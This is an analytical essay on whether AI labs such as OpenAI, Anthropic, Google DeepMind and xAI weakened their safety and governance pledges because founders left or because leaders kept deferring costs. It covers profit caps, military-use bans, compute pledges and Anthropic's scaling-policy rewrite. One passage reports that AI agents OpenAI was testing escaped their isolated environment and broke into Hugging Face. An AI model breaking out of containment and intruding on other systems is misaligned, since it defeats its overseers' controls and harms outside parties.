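These models all describe governments, so applying them to AI labs is an inference. It depends mostly on α. If α is 1, a leader cares as much about costs and benefits after leaving as before, the weight on period k is δ^k, and the bias disappears. So a founder who cares only about the lab's effect on the world should not have this bias, however insecure their job is.

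Several features of a lab could push α below 1, including how its leaders hold shares. An executive who would forfeit unvested shares on leaving, or who plans to sell their vested shares then, has less reason to care about how the lab does afterward. A founder who keeps a large stake after leaving still shares in the lab's profits and losses, which brings α closer to 1.

Leaders probably also care about credit and their careers. A chief executive who delays a model for a safety review has to explain the lost revenue to the board, and may lose a bonus or a future job over it. If the next chief executive holds the review, that person has to explain the loss instead. Leaders may also prefer to have money while they can choose how to spend it, as in Aguiar and Amador's case of parties that disagree about what to buy.

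For the bias to vanish, a founder must care as much about both safety and its costs after leaving as before. Suppose they care equally about safety, but lost revenue troubles them only half as much once somebody else runs the lab. In our example with a cost of 8, waiting one period still loses a benefit of 1 and saves 1.16, so the founder still waits. I expect equal concern about the costs to be rarer than equal concern about safety, since a departed founder can go on worrying about dangerous AI without worrying about a former employer's sales.

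Founders also differ from political parties in that they seldom return to power. *Replacement and Reputation* makes clear why this matters.

*Replacement and Reputation* (2025) covers politicians who leave office at random and for good, and who care only about their time in office. If such a leader has an 80% chance of staying in office each period, the risk of removal simply lowers the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, as ordinary impatience would. A founder like this would never want the project that costs 8 and wouldn't sincerely promise it.

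A founder who leaves for good but still cares half as much about what happens afterwards is present-biased. With the same 80% chance of staying in charge each year and an α of 0.5, the weights for the next three years are 0.855, 0.740 and 0.648, and the ratio between neighbouring years again climbs towards 0.95. This founder would most like the project to happen two years from now, and next year, if still in charge, will again prefer a two-year delay. The bias therefore arises only if founders care somewhat about what happens after they leave, but less than before.

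Such a delay may also require a founder with a fairly high risk of losing control. The lab's year-5 review has a cost of 10 and a discounted benefit of 13.3, so a founder with an α of 0.5 would cancel it only if they had at least about a 50% chance of losing control within the year. Even with an α of 0, the chance would have to be about 25%. A boardroom fight might create a risk that large, but normal turnover among chief executives probably wouldn't. Projects with small benefits spread over many years are easier to put off, because each year of delay loses so little.

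Founders who trust the next leader to carry out a pledge have a reason to leave it to them. Those who expect the next leader to drop it might act at once, or sign a long contract with an outside testing firm that would be expensive to cancel. A public pledge binds a successor much less. In Hatchondo and colleagues' model, bond lenders charge a patient borrower more if an impatient one may take over. Founders can promise a great deal on their successors' behalf without a similar charge for the risk that the successors will refuse.

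This complicates the test of asking whether the people who made a pledge would have kept it if they had still held control. A founder who puts off the review for fear of being replaced still holds control, so the test points to present bias even though the cause is the prospect of turnover. A change in the founder's position would give better evidence. If they stop putting off the review once they have secure voting control, or once they must hold their shares for years after leaving, the fear of replacement was probably responsible. If they keep putting it off, they may have ordinary present bias, or may never have meant to hold the review.

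## Who left OpenAI, and which of its pledges weakened under the people who made them?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has lost most of its founders and weakened several of its best-known pledges. Two founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, were at OpenAI both when it made these pledges and when it changed them. Altman has been a director, the chief executive or both since 2015, except for a few days in November 2023. Brockman has been a senior executive for the same period, apart from those days and a sabbatical in 2024. If turnover weakened the pledges, it probably did so by removing people who could have stopped Altman and Brockman.

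### Who held control from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 named eleven founders. Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, and the other nine were researchers and engineers, including Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba.

| Date | Leading executives | Directors | Owners and funders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2015 | Brockman, Sutskever | Altman and Musk as co-chairs | Donors only |
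| March 2019 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | Those three, Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Holden Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley, Shivon Zilis | Investors with capped returns, under a non-profit |
| Early November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Mira Murati | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Helen Toner | Microsoft, other investors and employees, still with capped returns |
| October 2025 | Altman, Brockman, Fidji Simo | Altman, D'Angelo, Bret Taylor (chair) and others who joined after November 2023 | Non-profit 26%, Microsoft about 27%, others 47%, with no cap |
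| Late 2026 | Altman, Brockman | Much the same board, plus David Vélez, Robin Vince and Paul Christiano | The same groups, diluted by a new share issue |

In September 2024, Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* counted three of the eleven founders still at OpenAI. By April 2026, The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* counted only Altman and Brockman. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* had announced in March 2026 that the third, Zaremba, was joining the Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, to lead its work on AI resilience. So three founders remain in the wider organization, two of them at the company.

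These counts overstate the founders' loss of control, because most of them never had much. Of the founders, only Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever sat on the board. Musk left it in February 2018 and Sutskever in November 2023.

The board changed more in the November 2023 crisis than at any other time. Three directors had already left that year without being replaced, leaving six, so four votes made a majority. On November 17, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and removed Brockman as chair. Sutskever had helped compile memos accusing Altman of deceiving colleagues, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026).

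Staff and investors, who had no vote, then got the decision reversed. Of roughly 770 employees, 702 signed a letter supporting Altman, and he was back within days. Of the four directors, Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board and D'Angelo kept his seat. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes the old directors as mostly technical and academic and the new ones as people from technology and business.

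OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors after the company's reorganization in October 2025. In July 2026 the Foundation added Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Both also joined the company's board. Later that year the Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and safety committee, but gave him no vote at the company. If nobody has left, the Foundation has eleven directors, of whom only Altman and D'Angelo were on the board before the crisis. Christiano, though new to the board, led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend, so he was there when it published its Charter in 2018.

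OpenAI had no investors until 2019, when it set up a company controlled by the non-profit. Microsoft then invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder. The 2025 reorganization turned the company into a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission as well as earn money, and gave its owners ordinary shares.

OpenAI then raised $122 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, The Next Web reported. If that valuation includes the new money, the new investors got about 14% of the company and the Foundation's 26% shrank to about 22%. The Foundation still has sole power to appoint directors, because that power comes from a special class of stock and doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares it holds. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates monitoring the reorganization, has asked OpenAI to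 confirm that this power will survive its planned stock market listing.

Executives below Altman and Brockman have come and gone much faster. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) lists three senior departures in April 2026. In July, OpenAI lost Simo, Altman's deputy, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Lightcap, a former chief operating officer who had been there since 2018, announced his exit in August. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) reports that the chief revenue officer, the head of ethics and the chief futurist also left around then.

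Brockman took over much of their work. He formally began leading product strategy in May and was running day-to-day operations by August, according to a report in The Verge cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The 2026 exits therefore put a founder in charge of more of the company, contrary to the common claim that OpenAI's founders have lost it to newcomers.

### Low turnover, but a shrinking minority

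Sherwood News asked a data firm to check the public employment records of the 702 people who signed the letter. By September 2024, only 41 of them, about 6%, had changed employers. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because people can be slow to update their profiles. The count also excludes many of the best-known people who left, because they hadn't signed the letter. Even if the true figure was twice as high, most of the staff had stayed.

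Hiring reduced the share of OpenAI's staff who had been there before the board crisis far more than resignations did. Over the same ten months, the company grew from about 770 people to 1,700. If 6% of the earlier staff had left, the rest made up only about 43% of the company. By July 2026 it had roughly 4,500 employees, according to The Information, so at most 17% could have joined before the crisis. If the earlier staff kept leaving at the rate Sherwood News found, the share would be about 14%.

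A new employee at OpenAI can become a veteran quickly. David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. He described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" in an essay quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

The 6% figure also hides big differences between teams. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024. He said about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work, and only about 16 were left by August 2024. This is one former employee's count, and some who stayed had moved to similar work on other teams. Still, nearly half of the group most likely to object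 if a safety pledge weakened had gone.

### Openness and the non-profit

In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI described itself as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world.

The founders' emails, many of which became public because Musk later sued OpenAI, show that they expected the openness to be temporary. In January 2016, less than a month after the announcement, Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the short and perhaps medium term because it helped with recruiting, and Musk replied, "Yup."

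OpenAI became less open. In its 2018 Charter, it warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how it was trained. Sutskever said at the time that the early approach to openness had been wrong. Turnover can't explain the change, because it happened before the board crisis, under Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

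Time inconsistency isn't a good explanation either, because the plan was to share at first and stop later, and it was carried out roughly as intended. The public had seen only the first half of that plan. Of the six explanations for a dropped pledge, the closest is that there was no real plan to keep this one for good.

The non-profit question is less clear because the founders never settled it among themselves. In his first email to Musk about the project, in May 2015, Altman suggested that the technology could belong to the world through some sort of non-profit, while the staff received start-up-like pay. That November, Musk wrote that an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better. In 2017 the leaders decided that they needed far more money than donors would give, and they discussed a for-profit company with Musk. The talks failed when Musk wanted control of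 the company. Altman then told Musk that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

In private notes from November 2017, which a court unsealed in January 2026, Brockman wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to the non-profit, because that would have been a lie if they switched to a benefit corporation three months later. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted the notes out of context. Still, the notes are strong evidence that, well before the structure changed, one of the people in control had no firm plan to keep it.

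When Musk's case came to trial in spring 2026, OpenAI argued that it had never promised to stay a non-profit and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit. It also denies that it stopped being a non-profit, and wrote in a 2025 statement that it "started as a nonprofit, remains one today, and will continue to be one". That is true of the Foundation, but not of the company that builds and sells the models.

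On the first point, OpenAI has a reasonable case. The 2015 announcement described what OpenAI was and how it meant to work, but set no time limit. A donor or recruit could still have taken it as a pledge, and Brockman's worry about lying suggests that he knew how such an assurance would sound. Whichever reading is right, three of the non-profit's founders helped set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk was the only founding director who had left by then. He is now a competitor, so he isn't a very good witness to what he would have done, and his 2017 emails suggest that he would also have created a for-profit, with himself in charge.

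The later directors tried to go further. In December 2024, when only two of OpenAI's nine directors had been on the board before the crisis, the company proposed a structure in which the non-profit would no longer control it. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Turnover can't explain why OpenAI took on investors, but it might help explain why the non-profit nearly lost control.

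### The Charter and the profit cap

OpenAI pledged in its Charter to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

Nobody has withdrawn this promise. Not For Private Gain notes that the Charter is still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact, and that the agreements behind the 2025 reorganization require the company to adopt and publish it. But the group found little public indication of how OpenAI now regards the obligation, and asked the company whether it is still committed and how it would carry out the promise.

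OpenAI's conduct doesn't suggest that it is preparing to stop competing. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If OpenAI is that close, its strongest rivals may be too, yet Axios reports that Brockman is trying to push OpenAI past Anthropic in sales to businesses. OpenAI can answer that no rival is ahead, or that none shares its values closely enough, and the Charter leaves that judgment to OpenAI, so it is hard to prove that it has broken the pledge. But if OpenAI has in practice abandoned the pledge, it did so under Altman and Brockman, who were both leaders of OpenAI when the pledge was published.

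When OpenAI created its for-profit company in March 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The cap was meant to ensure that most of the wealth would belong to the public if AGI made OpenAI enormously rich. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that investors, employees and the Foundation now all hold ordinary shares, which grow in value together.

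In return, the Foundation got a stake that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation may do well from the exchange if OpenAI becomes very successful, but it gave up most in the extreme case the cap was meant for, where profits far exceed the limit and nearly all the excess would have gone to the non-profit.

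Turnover is a more plausible explanation here than for any earlier change. Of the eight directors who oversaw the cap in 2019, only Altman and D'Angelo were still on the board when it approved the new terms. Many of the investors had changed as well. Microsoft and the first investors had accepted a cap, but those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 had the leverage to remove it, because they could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years.

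The 2019 directors might not have kept the cap. They adopted it when OpenAI had about 100 employees and no popular product, and they might have changed their minds once the company needed tens of billions of dollars. Sutskever later founded Safe Superintelligence, which has announced no profit cap, and Schulman went to Anthropic, which doesn't have one. These choices don't show what either man thought of OpenAI's cap, but they make it harder to argue that the people who left would have insisted on it.

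### Military use

OpenAI barred customers from using its models for "military and warfare" until January 2024, when it deleted those words from its usage policies. It kept its bans on developing weapons and on harming people. Anna Makanju, then its vice president of global affairs, said the old wording had made people think OpenAI prohibited many uses it would welcome. OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity.

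OpenAI changed its policy on military use about seven weeks after the board crisis. The board then consisted of Taylor, D'Angelo and the economist Lawrence Summers, so two of the three directors were new. Little besides the timing suggests that turnover explains the change. Executives normally set usage policies, there is no public sign that the board decided this one, and Altman was already chief executive when OpenAI banned military use. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, can't have been responsible, because he didn't join the board until June.

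The same leaders most likely changed their minds once they had particular military customers and uses in view. It is hard to tell from outside whether they had learned something new or their values had changed. They didn't return to the old position. In early 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with the Department of Defense, and Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, quit in response.

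### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly the specialized chips used to train and run models. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later.

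Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got anything close to 20%. OpenAI gave the team far less than the promised share in its quarterly compute budgets, and executives routinely refused when the team asked for extra chips between reviews. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Both were already senior figures at OpenAI when it made the pledge.

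The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that it got worse after the board crisis, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and the team lost the only member with enough influence to fight for its chips. One said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be true if the shortage began early and then deepened, but then a shift of power would explain only why it deepened. All six spoke anonymously and may well have sympathized with the team. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

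One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. Only the last reading could excuse that share, and it is hard to take seriously because OpenAI disbanded the team in its first year.

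If OpenAI's leaders had no schedule and no way to measure the share, perhaps they never really planned to provide it. They may also have been present-biased. With a quarterly budget, leaders must choose every three months between funding the pledge and funding products that are nearly ready, and a present-biased planner would prefer each time to put off most of the pledged spending until the fourth year.

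Altman's later statements could support either view. In August 2024, after the team was gone, he wrote that OpenAI was still committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. OpenAI told US senators that it had always meant the pledge that way. If Altman meant a real increase in spending, he seems to keep promising for later what he won't fund now. But if OpenAI could count safety testing that it was going to do anyway, it could repeat the promise without spending any more. We can't tell which reading is right without figures for what OpenAI counted.

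### Did the departures come first?

Leike resigned in May 2024, after months of refused requests. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. The shortage came before his resignation, so his leaving can't have caused it, but it did affect what happened next. He and Sutskever left within days of each other, and OpenAI then broke up the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members. With both leaders gone, nobody on the team was well placed to hold the company to the rest of the four-year promise.

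Kokotajlo told Goldman that his concerns about OpenAI's culture also began before the board crisis, and that he had already thought about leaving. He said the removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". He also warned of groupthink among those who stayed, because what people at a company consider reasonable depends on their incentives and on what most of their colleagues think. If he is right, each departure may make the remaining dissenters look a little more eccentric, though he didn't go that far himself. In his view, nobody coordinated the exits, and people were just giving up one by one.

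Heidecke left in July 2026 after a reorganization meant to merge safety work with research, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He had headed safety systems since 2024, when his predecessor left. Days after the news of his departure, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The weaknesses that allowed this had existed for weeks or longer, so it would be unfair to blame the incident on his absence.

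Robinson resigned three months later and cited the break-in. In his essay, he blamed OpenAI's habit of finding problems by trial and error, which he said guarantees periodic failures, and argued that the company should operate more like a nuclear power plant. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had a chance to consider big changes. He didn't say that newcomers had abandoned the founders' ideals. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures and pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

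Leike, Kokotajlo and Robinson all resigned after the problems they objected to had begun. The strongest case for a departure causing such problems, rather than following them, is Sutskever's. He lost his influence in November 2023, and his team then found compute harder to get. A list of resignation dates would miss this, because he did not formally leave until six months later.

### What the later directors have done

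The trial produced some evidence that OpenAI's current board is no weaker than the one that dismissed Altman, which counts against the idea that newcomers are generally worse at keeping safety promises. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined the board in August 2024, chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. He testified in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's questions or requests for data had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

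By contrast, Toner has said that Altman didn't tell the earlier board about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. If so, the board had no chance to delay it. The earlier directors could dismiss the chief executive, and did so once, but the later directors seem to have had a more regular say over releases.

Kolter was describing his own committee, though, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Not For Private Gain welcomed the testimony but found no evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, has any dedicated staff. The public also doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the problems that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. Taylor, who chairs the non-profit, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization", although its committee can block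 a release.

OpenAI's current leaders also have a mixed record on a pledge they made themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI published the latest version of its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. It promised to review the framework at least once a year and to update it before any model reached a "critical" level of dangerous ability. According to Not For Private Gain, by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated the framework for 17 months, even though it had designated its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI did pause some of Astra's training and testing, and in August it announced that it would revise the framework. Altman, Brockman and most of the directors were already in place when OpenAI made the promise, so new leadership doesn't explain the delay or the pause.

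### Where turnover could have made the difference

Turnover can't explain why OpenAI became less open or took on investors, because the company did both under its founders. It also does little to explain the end of the military ban or any neglect of the Charter, since Altman and Brockman were in charge before and after. It could explain part of the compute shortage, through Sutskever's loss of influence, but not the part that began before the crisis.

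Turnover might fully explain only one of these changes, the removal of the profit cap. It needed the agreement of a board and investors that had largely changed since 2019. But Altman was chief executive both when OpenAI adopted the cap and when it proposed to drop it, so the departures mattered only if someone who had left would have voted no and persuaded enough others. In November 2023, four of the six directors were willing to dismiss him. OpenAI says the board approved the new terms unanimously two years later.

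## Did labs that kept their founders keep their pledges?

OpenAI's record can't show how much turnover matters, because the same two founders led the company before and after nearly every change. If turnover is the main reason labs drop pledges, labs whose founders stayed should have kept their pledges better. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI allow a rough check, because their founders had very different amounts of control. Anthropic's founders run the company, DeepMind's founders sold theirs to Google in 2014, and at xAI one founder kept control while the others left.

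### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities were. Anthropic placed its existing models at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later. If its safeguards fell behind its models, it wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

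Anthropic did not make this promise depend on what other labs did. In a footnote on how to rate models, it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. But it reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to cover a rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

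Anthropic also drew attention to the promise in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, where it called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the promise as the company's "core commitment". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from March 2025, still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

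Eleven months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, but both depend on what its competitors do. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic needs time to match them.

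### Who was there, and who decided

All of Anthropic's founders appear to have been at the company when it made this change, whether they are counted as seven or eight. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, reports that seven people will share the founders' special vote under the October 2026 filing. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, notes that the filing leaves out Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder. A March 2026 profile by Contrary Research names Mann and the other seven, and lists him as head of Anthropic Labs.

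Founders were also responsible for making sure Anthropic followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. Co-founder Sam McCandlish was the first Responsible Scaling Officer, and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, took over in October 2024. Chief executive Dario Amodei and this officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. New directors therefore couldn't have rewritten the policy over Amodei's objections.

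The staff and board around the founders changed a lot. Palazzolo, in *Anthropic*, puts the staff at around 3,000 in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023, so at most about a tenth had been there when Anthropic made the promise. Three of the six directors in February 2026 (Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell) had also joined after the promise.

A relative newcomer, Holden Karnofsky, also led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began pushing for the change the next month and takes significant responsibility for it. He is hardly a typical successor, though, because in 2023 he helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of such policies, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder.

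The people who made this pledge dropped it while they were still in control, which makes it the clearest case among the major labs of a pledge that weakened without its makers losing power.

### Why the founders changed course

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models by then passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards for the higher levels. In the policy itself, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

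Karnofsky puts less weight on politics, which he says was old news by 2026. He thought the old policy was badly designed. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would cross thresholds requiring protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. He also felt enormous pressure to declare models below the thresholds, because admitting otherwise would have had such serious consequences. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, though.

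Present bias doesn't explain this very well, because Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise for all later dates and did so before the promise required a pause.

Some of Anthropic's smaller changes look more like present bias because they came just before a requirement was due. In 2023 it promised to define its ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model. It dropped that rule in March 2025, saying the rule added needless complexity, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of danger thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, and it activated ASL-3 safeguards that same month. Anthropic said the threats covered by ASL-3 didn't warrant such protection. That may be true, but the timing makes it hard to rule out convenience as a motive.

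New information explains part of the larger change, but it wasn't much of a surprise. Anthropic knew in 2023 that the higher levels might require research breakthroughs, and Karnofsky says he already thought models couldn't be secured against states if powerful AI arrived very soon. It is therefore fair to ask whether Anthropic ever really planned to pause alone.

Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies and that METR had suggested escape clauses from the start. But he was not at Anthropic in 2023, so his account is better evidence of his own intentions than of the founders'. In the LessWrong comments on his post, one critic says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another says that people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what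 to whom, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

The critics have the stronger case about the public pledge. Anthropic stated the promise plainly and advertised it, and even a neutral summary in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it as a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. The founders' private intentions remain unknown.

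The same founders kept the parts of the policy that were practical to carry out. Anthropic reports that it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, including filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made these filters as hard to get around without this policy or one very much like it.

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He was not a founder, and his departure can't have caused the policy change, which came seven months earlier. But it shows that a lab can keep its founders and still lose people who no longer trust it.

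### DeepMind's founders stayed, under a new owner

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. They sold it to Google in 2014, reportedly on the condition that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. Hassabis later confirmed this in an interview, but the companies never published the terms. Hassabis and Legg stayed, while Suleyman went on leave in 2019, moved to Google at the end of that year and left in 2022.

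Google made a broader pledge of its own in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract with the Pentagon. It promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it removed that promise from its AI principles. James Manyika, who had joined Google in 2022, and Hassabis, who was still DeepMind's chief executive, signed the accompanying blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

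Sundar Pichai, who announced Google's 2018 pledge as chief executive, still held that job in 2025. DeepMind's earlier condition is harder to judge because its founders gave up final control in 2014, and an executive may sign a policy he would not have chosen. Hassabis's signature shows he was willing to defend the change in public, but not what an independent DeepMind would have done.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). DeepMind builds Gemini, so the condition its founders reportedly won no longer holds in practice. More than 580 employees signed a letter against the deal, and some of DeepMind's London staff began a union drive in May. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over the deal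 in June. His resignation, like those at OpenAI, came after the decision he objected to.

Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive on August 5, 2026 and became its chairman. Two people familiar with his thinking said nobody had forced him out (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who joined DeepMind in its early days, now runs it without the title of chief executive and reports to Pichai. He told staff in a memo that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). If DeepMind weakens another pledge, turnover will be a more plausible explanation than it was in 2025.

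### xAI kept one founder and lost the rest

Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with eleven co-founders. Six had left by mid-February 2026, and all eleven had reportedly left by the end of March. Musk controlled the company throughout.

xAI began as a benefit corporation, much the same kind of company that OpenAI became in 2025. It had ended that status by May 9, 2024, as CNBC found in Nevada's company records more than a year later. At most one co-founder had left by then, so the exodus can't explain the decision. Musk was suing OpenAI at about the same time for abandoning its non-profit mission. xAI gave no public explanation.

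xAI also missed a deadline that it had set itself. In February 2025 it published a draft of its rules for managing severe risks and promised a revised version within three months. The new version came out in August. A leader who means to do something but keeps putting it off would produce this sort of delay, though so would a young company that was simply disorganized.

SpaceX, which Musk also controls, bought xAI in February 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes SpaceX as xAI's owner. Musk can still decide whether xAI keeps its pledges, so counting changes of ownership would overstate turnover there, just as counting founders would understate it at DeepMind.

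### Comparing the cases

| Lab and date | Founders present | Had the owner changed? | What happened to the pledge | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI, by May 2024 | Musk and at least ten of eleven others | No | Ended benefit-corporation status | None in public |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Hassabis and Legg, but not Suleyman | Yes, in 2014 | Google removed its ban on weapons and some surveillance | Global competition, and a belief that democracies should lead |
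| xAI, May 2025 | Musk and most of the others | Merged with X, also Musk's, in March 2025 | Missed its deadline for risk rules by about three months | None in public |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | All | New investors, but no takeover | Made its promise to pause depend on rivals | Ambiguous thresholds, little regulation, and safeguards too hard to achieve alone |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All | No takeover | Kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | Not applicable |

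The last row comes from the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use several companies' models for classified work. Nolan reports that OpenAI, xAI, Google and others signed deals, while Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Anthropic's founders were willing to accept heavy penalties to keep one pledge in the same year that they gave up another.

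But founders also led two of the companies that signed. Altman and Brockman were running OpenAI, and Musk controlled xAI. So keeping its founders was not enough to make a lab refuse to sign. The founders' beliefs seem to have mattered more than whether they were still there.

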